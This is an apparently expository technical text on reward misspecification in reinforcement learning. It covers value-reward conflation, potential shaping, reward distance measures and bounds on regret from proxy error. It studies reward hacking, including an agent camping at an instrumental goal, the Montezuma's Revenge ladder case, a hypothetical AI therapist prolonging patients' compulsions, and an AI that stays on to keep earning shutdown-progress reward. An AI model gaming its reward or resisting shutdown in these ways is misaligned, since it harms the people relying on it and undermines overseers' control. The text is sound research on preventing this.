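The credit for waiting was an arbitrary mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a much more natural mistake creates the same trap. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help the person reach the terminal ones. A designer who gives some reward for an instrumental goal confuses how good a state is in itself with how good its prospects are.

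To define the mistake exactly, they use long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. The value V* of a state is then the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average, if the agent starts there and follows the best policy. A proxy conflates reward and value if, after multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant, we get

(1 − β)R + βV*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. With β = 0.05, for example, the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value.

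Their example has three states. The common state has a true reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1 and the terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent can move or stay. When it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability p and otherwise remains where it is. When it moves from the instrumental goal, it always reaches the terminal goal, and from there it always returns to the common state. (The paper writes ε for p, but here ε is the uniform error.)

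The best policy is to keep moving, which earns p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p) per step on average. The worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment because no policy can do worse.

When M = 20 and p = 0.01, an agent that keeps moving reaches the terminal goal once every 102 steps on average and earns a true reward of about 0.19 per step. If the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 = 1 and is correct everywhere else, staying at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while moving earns an average of only 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

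The terminal goal still has by far the largest reward under this proxy. The agent avoids it because each visit is followed by a long stay in the common state, while the instrumental goal gives a steady reward. If the agent could leave the common state sooner, the same proxy would do no harm. At p = 1/15, the value the paper uses to draw its diagrams, moving has an average proxy reward of 1.24, which is more than staying gives. A credit of M/20 traps the agent only if p is below 1/19.

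Theorem 1 in the paper covers all such proxies. For any β > 0, if a proxy conflates reward and value to at least degree β, then every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true average of −1 when M is large enough and p is small enough. In the extended version, Marklund and colleagues prove that M above 9/β² and p below β/3 are enough. With β = 0.1, that means a terminal reward above 900 and a probability below 1/30.

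This seems to contradict the bound, since a slight error leads to the worst possible result. But the error is slight only as a mixing proportion. V* at the instrumental goal grows with M, because the terminal goal is one step away, so even a small share of V* can change the reward there by a lot. The table shows the smallest share of V* that makes the agent stay when p = 0.01, with V* set to 0 at the common state:

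| Terminal reward M | Smallest share of V* that traps the agent | Reward error at the instrumental goal | True loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 991 | 981 |

As M grows, the harmful share shrinks towards 1%, but the per-step error it causes grows almost a thousandfold. In each row the agent loses slightly less per step than the largest error in its reward, well within the limit of 2ε. In the theorem, the degree of conflation is also fixed before the environment is chosen. In any one environment of this kind, a small enough degree does no harm. With M = 20 and p = 0.01, for example, the designer can mix in up to 6% of V* and the agent still behaves perfectly.

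Marklund and colleagues also illustrate the result with a triangle that has one corner for each state. Each point in the triangle is a way of dividing time among the three states. Policies can reach only the points in a smaller triangle inside it, whose corners are staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal and always moving. At p = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends only 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal, so the inner triangle is almost flat.

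A reward is an arrow on this picture, and the best policy is the corner of the inner triangle that lies farthest in the arrow's direction. With the terminal goal at the top, the arrow for the true reward points almost straight up, because M is large. The edge that joins always moving to staying at the instrumental goal is nearly level, so a line at right angles to it also points almost straight up. Always moving is better when the arrow is on one side of this line, and staying is better when it is on the other. V* is high at the instrumental goal as well as at the terminal goal, so its arrow leans towards the instrumental side. Tilting the true reward only slightly towards V* is enough to move its arrow across the line.

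### The same example with a finite horizon

As γ approaches 1, maximizing discounted reward approaches maximizing the long-run average, so the theorem describes an agent with an infinite horizon. With discounting, we can find the horizon at which the agent changes its behavior.

At the instrumental goal, the agent collects a proxy reward of M/20 today whatever it does. If it moves to the terminal goal, it adds M tomorrow, which is worth γM now, ignoring whatever follows. If it stays forever, it adds M/20 on every later day, which is worth γh × M/20 now. Staying therefore gives the higher proxy return once h exceeds 20, which is M divided by the per-step proxy reward of M/20. In the waiting example, the per-step proxy reward equaled the error because waiting had a true reward of 0. Here the true reward is −1, so the error is M/20 + 1, but the agent compares only proxy rewards.

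An agent that moves on will eventually return to the instrumental goal, and those later visits also have some value. Including them raises the threshold from 20 to about 24.5 when p = 0.01. At p = 1/15, the agent returns sooner, and no horizon is long enough to keep it there. For M = 20 and p = 0.01, the proxy overestimates by 2 at the instrumental goal and is right elsewhere, so the one-sided bound on the regret from that goal is 2h.

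| Effective horizon h | What the agent does | Regret | Bound 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Moves on | 0 | 40 |
| 25 | Stays | 47 | 50 |
| 100 | Stays | 137 | 200 |
| 1,000 | Stays | 1,205 | 2,000 |

This table shows both effects of a longer horizon. The regret jumps from zero to more than 40 when the agent changes its behaviour. After that, each extra step of horizon adds about 1.2, because the agent loses true reward at every step it stays. Shortly after the switch, the regret is close to the bound, because the agent is nearly indifferent under the proxy and almost all of the overestimate becomes real loss.

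### How a learned reward picks up value

Designers often add rewards for progress because an agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly. Potential shaping does this safely by subtracting the credit for a good state when the agent leaves it. But conflation can also arise unintentionally if a program learns the reward from human choices.

In the standard method, people compare two short clips of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The program then looks for a reward that explains the choices, assuming that people judge each clip by the total reward in it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, illustrates a problem with this assumption using a robot that looks for treasure on a grid. If only the treasure has a reward, the assumption implies that people are indifferent between any two clips in which the robot doesn't reach it. Real people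 would presumably prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

Marklund and colleagues model such a person as someone who judges a clip by its rewards plus the value V* of the state where it ends. Theorem 2 covers the simplest case, where each clip is a single step and both clips start in the same state. The starting state contributes equally to both, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in V* between the two final states. The program attributes this difference to reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the reward it learns is exactly V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

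Theorem 3 shows that, with this learned reward, the agent in the three-state example settles at the instrumental goal for every p between 0 and 1, provided that M exceeds (1 + p + p²)/(1 − p²). With p = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough, so the trap no longer requires a very large M. For M = 20, and relative to 0 at the common state, the learned reward is about 18.6 at the instrumental goal, which is almost as high as the 19.8 at the terminal goal one step away.

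With longer clips, the program learns a blend of reward and value instead of V*. Marklund and colleagues say that this also leads to severe misalignment, though Theorem 3 covers only single steps. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a possible remedy in which the program assumes that people take future prospects into account, and learns the reward and the value separately from the same choices. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult.

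### When to expect the trap

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often;
- some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

They suggest that both could occur in practice. In one hypothetical case, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for gradually longer periods. If the learned reward credits each short abstention, and a cured patient leaves, the therapist can earn more reward by having the patient repeat short abstentions forever. In another, people want an AI system to shut down, but the learned reward credits steps towards shutdown, so the system has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

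In a documented case from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the agent shows the learned reward rising as it climbs. Finishing the level would have ended the game and cut off all further reward, while the top of the ladder was easy to reach and the agent could stay there indefinitely. This fits both properties well, but the video shows an agent at only one horizon, so it doesn't show whether a more short-sighted agent would have gone on to the key.

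Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for environments with the two properties to future work. They also doubt that a learned reward would ever be an exact mixture of reward and value in a real setting. They still expect people's anticipation of future rewards to influence the learned reward heavily, but they have not yet found a good formal definition of that looser kind of conflation.

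## Which differences between rewards count as error

The uniform error ε includes even differences that don't affect what the agent does. Suppose the workshop's bookkeeper credits every day with a subsidy of 5, whatever the operator does. Then ε = 5, and at γ = 0.9 the bound on regret is 100. The actual regret is zero, because the subsidy raises the value of every policy by 50.

### Constants and units

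Since a constant is harmless, we can take out the best one before measuring the error. Let M be the largest value of R − R̂ and m the smallest. Adding (M + m)/2 to every proxy reward doesn't change the agent's choice, and it leaves errors of at most (M − m)/2 in either direction. The uniform error is now half the spread M − m, so

regret ≤ (M − m)/(1 − γ).

This bound is never worse than the original, because the spread can't exceed 2ε. If the proxy only overestimates, the spread is at most ε, which gives the halved bound again.

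The constant has to apply at every step, including those after a task ends. The credit of 0.02 for waiting did harm because the agent stopped receiving it after finishing the task. If the proxy had added 0.02 to every reward, before and after finishing, the agent would have finished at every horizon.

The units of the reward don't matter either. If the bookkeeper records the workshop's rewards in cents, a repair costs 200 instead of 2 and ε is 198, but every policy's value is multiplied by 100, so the policies stay in the same order. Any other positive factor also preserves the order, but a negative factor reverses it.

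### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a much larger family of harmless changes in 1999. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the one after that, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀) on every path. This shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

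In the workshop, let Φ be 10 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. With γ = 0.9, and averaging over whether a fast day breaks the machine, the rewards become:

| Day | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast running | 1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Slow running | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Repair | −2 | +9 | 7 |

Slow running is still better than fast running by 0.48 (−2 against −2.48), even though the shaped reward is positive for repairs and negative for every day of production. Breaking the machine on purpose to collect the 7 brings no advantage, because the shaping terms cancel. A day that breaks the machine gets 9 less from shaping than a day that doesn't, and the repair that follows gets 10 more than a day of slow running would, which is worth 9 after a day's discounting. The uniform error is 9 and the spread bound is 109. If Φ were 10,000 instead of 10, both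 would be a thousand times larger and the regret would still be zero.

A designer who rewards an instrumental goal directly leaves out the penalty that potential-based shaping applies when the agent moves on from a high-potential state. Shaping can also change the optimal policy in tasks that end after T steps, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the final state. Giving all final states the same potential solves this if every episode has the same length. If lengths vary, that potential has to be zero.

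Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is a form of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. They also report the converse, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved, that for any added reward that isn't potential shaping, there is some environment and original reward where adding it makes every previously optimal policy suboptimal.

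### A tighter bound

The proxy λR̂ + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) has the same best policies as R̂ for every potential Φ and every λ above 0. The bound therefore applies to all these versions, and we can use the one that lies closest to R. If ε* is the smallest uniform error we can reach this way, then

regret ≤ 2ε*/(1 − γ).

In a finite problem with a known R, finding ε* is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve quickly.

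The improvement can be large. When the bookkeeper recorded repairs at 1 instead of 2, the original bound was 20 and the regret was 0.48. Let Φ be 1 for a broken machine and 0 for a working one. Shaping then subtracts 1 from the repair reward, which corrects it, and adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the reward for a fast day. Recording the cost of each repair as 1 too low is equivalent to recording the reward for each fast day as 0.09 too high, because a fast day leads to a repair the next day one time in ten. The spread is now 0.09, so the bound falls to 0.9. The best Φ, with λ = 1, lowers it to 0.83.

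At γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives a tighter bound of 9.0, compared with an original bound of 200 and a regret of 7.0. The tighter bound still grows with the horizon because the operator makes the same mistake every day.

Shaping doesn't help with the faulty counter that credited empty running with 1. Empty running and slow running both start and end with a working machine, so shaping adds the same amount to each and can't close the gap between their errors. With λ = 1 the bound stays at 10.

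The factor λ multiplies the proxy rather than the true reward so that regret stays in units of the true reward. It also caps the bound, because as λ approaches 0 the proxy disappears and ε* depends only on how much the true reward differs between policies. For the wrong repair bill, this limit gives a bound of 0.48, which is exactly the regret. The two are equal because the proxy leads to the worse of the only two available policies, and 0.48 is the whole difference between them.

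### Shaping built for another discount

The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping is the γ the agent plans with. Suppose the designer builds the shaping for γ and the agent plans, and is judged, with γ′. Harmless shaping would have been γ′Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), so an error of

(γ − γ′)Φ(next state)

remains at every step. With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.999 and Φ between 0 and 10, this error lies between −0.09 and 0. Its spread is 0.09, the agent's effective horizon is 1,000, and the regret can be as large as 90.

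A simple case shows where the 90 comes from. An agent chooses once between a north site and a south site and then stays there. The north site has a true reward of 0.08 per step from the next step on, the south site has 0, and Φ is 10 at the north site and 0 everywhere else. The shaping adds 9.9 to the reward for going north and subtracts 0.1 for each step the agent stays there. At γ = 0.99 the discounted penalties add up to 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, which cancels the bonus, so the agent goes north. At γ′ = 0.999 they add up to 99.9, which leaves a net penalty of 90. This exceeds the north site's true value of 79.9, so the agent goes south and loses that value. The regret would approach 90 as the true reward per step at the north site rose toward about 0.0901.

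When shaping built for horizon h is reused at a longer planning horizon h′, the loss is at most (h′/h − 1) times the spread of Φ, here 9 × 10 = 90. When h′ is shorter than h, the bound is (1 − h′/h) times the spread, which never exceeds the spread. For example, an agent that plans and is judged at γ = 0.99 loses at most 9 from shaping built for γ = 0.999. Reusing old shaping is therefore much riskier when the horizon gets longer than when it gets shorter.

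### Inferring a reward with the wrong discount

A designer who still has Φ can rebuild the shaping for the new discount. This is harder with a reward learned from data, because its shaping isn't listed separately. The problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act. It requires a model of how a reward leads to behaviour. In common models, people always choose the best action, choose better actions more often, or maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. All of these models include a discount factor, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

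Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error in this discount factor removes the guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one. They measured closeness on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. When the model's discount factor differs from the person's, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, and at 0.5 the two rewards are almost unrelated. The theorem covers all three common models and requires only an environment in which actions make some difference.

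The leftover term is again the reason. Behaviour under a given discount looks the same however much shaping the reward contains, so the data don't limit the size of Φ. Two rewards that are equivalent at γ = 0.990 differ by an effective 0.001 × Φ(next state) at γ = 0.991, and if Φ is large enough, this difference outweighs the rest of the reward. In the example with the two sites, the damage stayed finite because Φ was at most 10.

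The discount result is a worst case over all possible rewards, so it doesn't mean that a program with a slightly wrong discount will usually learn a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance could restore a guarantee, but the designer would have to be sure that the true reward wasn't among them. They prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities, but a program that misjudges how randomly people act can still recover the right ranking of policies. It is still unknown whether the discount result extends to people who discount hyperbolically, meaning more steeply over short delays than over long ones.

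### Measuring the distance between two rewards

How many differences are harmless altogether? In a fixed environment, a theorem from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. (For example, paying 2 on a coin toss is equivalent to paying 1 for certain.)

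*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's return and lowers the true return. In its example, a robot's owner wants three rooms cleaned and cares about them equally. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, rewarding it for two of them is unhackable, even though this doesn't match the owner's full ranking. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. The paper proves that once the agent can also choose at random, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward gives every policy the same return. Almost every real proxy is hackable by this standard, so a designer needs to know how far it is from the true reward.

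One way to test a proxy reward is to train an agent on it and measure how well the agent does. This takes a lot of computation, and poor performance may result from the training rather than the reward. Good performance can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A above C and C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

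Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the rewards directly. It first replaces each reward by a standard version,

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where s′ is the next state and the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. If the reward contains −Φ(s), so does the average reward for leaving s, and the subtraction removes it. The average for leaving s′ removes γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a set of sample transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation.

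Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K is the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which either reward's best policy visits some transition more often than the samples do. The horizon appears exactly as in the simple bound. The constant is generous, however. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret can't exceed 2/(1 − γ), so with K and ‖R‖ both equal to 1 the guarantee is informative only for a distance below 1/8, or a correlation above 0.97.

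K can also be very large. The same team built a reward for a simulated maze that was correct except near a decoy state, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the correct reward was 0.00005 on samples from an expert, who never went near the decoy, and 0.397 on samples that mixed expert and random movement. Agents trained on this reward did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards in the study.

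Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) found a different weakness of EPIC in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Because EPIC draws s and s′ independently, it also compares rewards on impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Learned rewards are not trained on such moves, so their values there are arbitrary. To demonstrate the problem, Wulfe and colleagues took a good reward for a navigation task and replaced it with noise on impossible moves only. Agents trained on the altered reward did as well as before, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.6. In a robot-arm task with random sampling, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned by regression (0.182), although agents trained on the preference-based reward scored 33, compared with 82 for the regression-based one.

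Wulfe and colleagues' own measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment instead. It gave the noisy reward a distance of 0 and ranked the two learned rewards correctly. But they prove no regret bound for DARD, so it doesn't show how losses grow with the horizon. It uses γ only to remove the shaping. They also warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as happens in robotics with short time steps.

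*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises both DARD and EPIC. DARD still uses some impossible moves, so it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that are both zero on every possible move, as in a loop of three states where actions make no difference. The paper argues that EPIC's regret bound is useless when a reward is very large but the best and worst policies earn almost the same, because the bound is proportional to the reward's size. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

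Part of this disagreement is about purpose. EPIC's authors wanted a distance that stays valid when the environment changes, and they note that no such distance can guarantee a minimum regret, because in an environment where actions have no effect every policy earns the same. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) fixes the environment and asks for more. One version takes any policy π, with value V^π, and replaces each reward by the expected value of

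R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′).

This is potential shaping with V^π as the potential, averaged over the next state. STARC then divides the result by its norm to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

For every distance of this type, Skalse and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant U times the distance times the gap in true value between the best and worst policies. They also prove a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, with a correspondingly large loss of true value. Any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors.

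The theorem depends implicitly on the horizon, because its proof uses the same argument as the simple bound and puts the factor 1/(1 − γ) inside U. The distance also depends on γ. In the example with the two sites, the STARC distance between the shaped and true rewards is 0 at γ = 0.99. It rises to 1, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale, at γ = 0.999, where different options are optimal under the two rewards in the example's only choice.

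In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. All of these environments used γ = 0.95, so the tests don't show how well any of the distances predicts regret at longer horizons. In a larger simulated robot task, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. Their estimate was 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and the same reward with its sign reversed. The estimates were in the right order, but noise made them too inaccurate for anything but ranking.

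## Small average error and rarely visited states

The simple bound assumes that the proxy is nearly right at every state. In the comments on the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. His examples include the British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, and the Soviet nail factories that were rewarded by the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The proxy was a reasonable guide as long as people hunted snakes or made ordinary nails, but it failed when the reward gave them a reason to do something else.

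Abram Demski made a similar point in a comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*. He thought it more realistic to assume a low average error over some distribution, such as the plans people might think up. The error could still be very large in a few cases, for example where an agent can fool the proxy completely, and an agent that maximises the proxy may well choose those cases. A second commenter, apparently David Manheim, added that the result assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversary. The δ term for an imperfect planner already allows for a wrong model, but addressing Demski's point would require a different bound.

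### Averaging over the states a policy visits

Langlois's one-sided conditions already require accuracy only where the best policy and the agent's policy go. To turn them into a bound on averages, write E(π) for the average of |R − R̂| over the states and actions that a policy π visits, weighted by its occupancies. The occupancies add up to h, so scoring π with the wrong reward misstates its value by at most E(π) × h. Using this in the first and third steps of the proof, in place of εh, gives

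regret ≤ [E(π*) + E(π̂)]/(1 − γ),

where π* is the best policy and π̂ is the agent's. The proxy can now be wildly wrong at a state, provided that neither policy spends much time there.

A designer usually knows the average error over some training data instead. Call it ē, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the data that comes from state s and action a. The coverage ratio C(π) is the largest factor by which π visits some state and action more often than the data do, with its occupancies scaled to sum to 1. No error can then count more than C(π) times as heavily for the policy as it does in the data, so E(π) is at most C(π) × ē and

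regret ≤ [C(π*) + C(π̂)] × ē/(1 − γ).

If a policy visits something that the data don't contain at all, its coverage ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

Learning programs often minimise squared error, for which a similar bound holds. E(π) is at most the root-mean-square error in the data times the square root of the sum of d(s, a)²/μ(s, a), where d is the scaled occupancy. This sum lies between 1 and C(π), and it is less sensitive than C(π) to a single rare state that the policy hardly visits.

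The designer can estimate ē by checking samples, and C(π*) is modest if the data include good behaviour. C(π̂) is the difficult term because the agent chooses π̂ by optimising the proxy. If the proxy overstates the reward in some state, the agent has an incentive to go there, however rare that state is in the data.

### A state twenty steps away

Suppose an agent is in a state where the true reward and the proxy reward are both 0.5 per step. It can reach another state in twenty steps, with no reward on the way, and stay there forever. In that state the true reward is 0 per step, but the proxy reward is 1. The state makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training data and the proxy is right everywhere else, so the average error is 0.0001.

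Under the proxy, staying is worth 0.5h and the detour is worth γ²⁰h. The last column of the table shows the simple bound we would get if we mistook the average error for a uniform one.

| Effective horizon h | Value of staying | Proxy value of the detour | What the agent does | Regret | 2ēh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.2 | Stays | 0 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.2 | Stays | 0 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 25 | 33 | Leaves | 25 | 0.01 |
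| 100 | 50 | 82 | Leaves | 50 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 980 | Leaves | 500 | 0.2 |

The agent switches when γ²⁰ reaches one half, at a horizon of about 29. At longer horizons, it loses everything it could have earned. At a horizon of 100, the loss is 2,500 times what one would expect from the average error.

The average-error bound does cover this case. At a horizon of 100, the agent spends 82% of its discounted time in the distant state, about 8,200 times the state's share of the data. Multiplying that ratio by the average error and by h gives 82, the amount by which the proxy overvalues the detour. The regret accounts for 50 of this, and the other 32 is the detour's lead over staying when both are scored by the proxy.

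A longer horizon therefore raises the bound both by adding terms to the sum of errors and by making a distant, unchecked state worth reaching, which raises E(π̂) from 0 to about 0.5 at the switch. After the switch, E(π̂) cannot exceed 1, so the regret again grows roughly in proportion to h.

A designer who checks 1,000 random samples from the data would miss the distant state nine times out of ten. The number of places to check also grows with the horizon. With the same rewards, the agent will leave for an overrated state up to 6 steps away at a horizon of 10, 68 steps away at a horizon of 100 and 692 steps away at a horizon of 1,000. On an open grid where the agent moves in four directions, those distances put 85, about 9,400 and about 960,000 cells within reach, and the agent will leave if even one of them is overrated.

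### Limiting the coverage ratio

Demski suggested that quantilisers do better than maximisers when only the average error is small. A quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016, draws plans from a trusted source, such as a human operator's usual behaviour, and picks at random among the best-scoring fraction q. With q = 1%, no plan is more than 100 times as likely as in the source. If the training data come from the same source, the coverage ratio is at most 100 at every horizon. In the example, the agent could then spend at most 1% of its discounted time in the distant state, and the proxy would overvalue its policy by at most 1 at a horizon of 100.

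For this to work, each plan has to cover the whole task, which limits what the agent can gain. Suppose the reward at each step varies independently in the source, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 undiscounted steps, the best 1% of plans earn about 2.7 more than average, or 0.027 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the gain is only 0.0027 per step, because high and low rewards largely cancel out in a long plan.

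A quantiliser that chooses each action separately doesn't have this problem. By picking from the best 1% of actions at every step, it gains about 0.27 per step for a task of any length. But its protection weakens as the number of steps grows, because each choice can make an action up to 1/q times as likely. A state that takes 20 particular actions to reach can therefore become (1/q)²⁰ times as likely. Even with q = 0.9, which rules out only the worst tenth of actions, this factor is about 8 after 20 steps and over a billion after 200. The only remaining limit is that a policy can spend at most all its time in one state, which caps the coverage ratio at 10,000 in the example.

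The horizon does not matter when the agent makes only one choice, as in best-of-N sampling, where a program draws N answers from a reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. An answer can be kept only if it is drawn, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. If the proxy overrates 1 answer in 10,000 by 1, it overvalues the kept answer by at most 0.01 on average for N = 100. For N = 10,000, the draws include an overrated answer 63% of the time.

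*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of error that equals the mean squared error when a parameter β is 0. As β grows, the measure gives more weight to large errors and approaches the worst squared error. For the 1-in-10,000 mistake, it is 0.0001 at β = 0, 0.12 at β = 10 and 0.91 at β = 100. In the paper's softened version of best-of-N, β also sets how strongly the program favours high-scoring answers, so a proxy that looks accurate by the measure for weak optimisation can look very inaccurate by the measure for strong optimisation.

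### Penalising unfamiliar states

A designer can also penalise the agent for departing from known behaviour, instead of capping the coverage ratio. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy that already behaves acceptably. They require only a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as an agent optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy.

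Their main theorem compares the base policy with any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits:

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are differences in average reward per discounted step, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. χ² is the sum of d²/μ, minus 1, where μ denotes the base policy's scaled occupancies. It is zero if the two policies have the same occupancies.

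Testing this on the distant state requires some ordinary variation in reward, so suppose the reward for staying varies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the proxy tracks it exactly, which gives a correlation of 0.995. At a horizon of 100, the detour has a proxy gain of 3.2 standard deviations, but χ² is about 6,700 and the penalty is 8.2 standard deviations. This calculation leaves out the states on the way, which hardly matter if they are at least as common in the data as the distant state. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.50 per step, which still allows all of it to be lost.

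An agent can avoid this loss by maximising the proxy gain minus the penalty. The same calculation gives about −5 for the detour and 0 for staying, so the agent stays. Laidlaw and colleagues propose this difference as a training objective. If the agent finds a policy for which the difference is positive, its true reward has certainly improved, but they don't guarantee that such a policy exists.

The theorem concerns averages per step, so the total loss it allows still grows with h. The horizon also affects χ². For the detour, χ² rises from about 4,500 at a horizon of 50 to 9,600 at a horizon of 1,000.

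Developers of language models commonly penalize differences between the two policies' choices of action in each state, instead of differences between their occupancies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this fails over longer horizons, where a small change in action at one state can make a bad state much more likely. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs. In the example, an agent that leaves the honest state with a probability of 1% at each step would spend 8% of its discounted time elsewhere at γ = 0.9, 50% at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.999.

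The experiments compared the two kinds of penalty in simulations where agents gave insulin to patients, set lockdown rules, drove some of the cars on a motorway, or watered tomatoes on a grid. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best version of each penalty.

| Task | Proxy, no penalty | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
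|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Lockdowns | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

In the insulin task, the agent with the action penalty was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin, but these small differences moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty recovered most of the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy in that task, but much less in the lockdown task. These results use the best penalty strength for each method. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength from the theory, which requires an estimate of r.

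### Stopping before the reward falls

The paper version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and others, instead limits how far the agent optimises. Its picture is similar to the triangle in the three-state example, but it covers any finite MDP. Each policy is a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. Training on the proxy roughly follows the steepest route uphill.

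At first the route follows the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return also rises. When the route reaches a face of the solid, it turns to follow that face, and the true return may start to fall. It turns again at each new face, and the proxy return never rises faster after a turn than before.

This suggests a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The agent should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate. For θ = 30°, that is half the initial rate. Beyond this point, the return would fall under at least one reward within θ of the proxy. The paper proves that the rule prevents any fall in the true return, provided that the angle is in fact no larger than θ.

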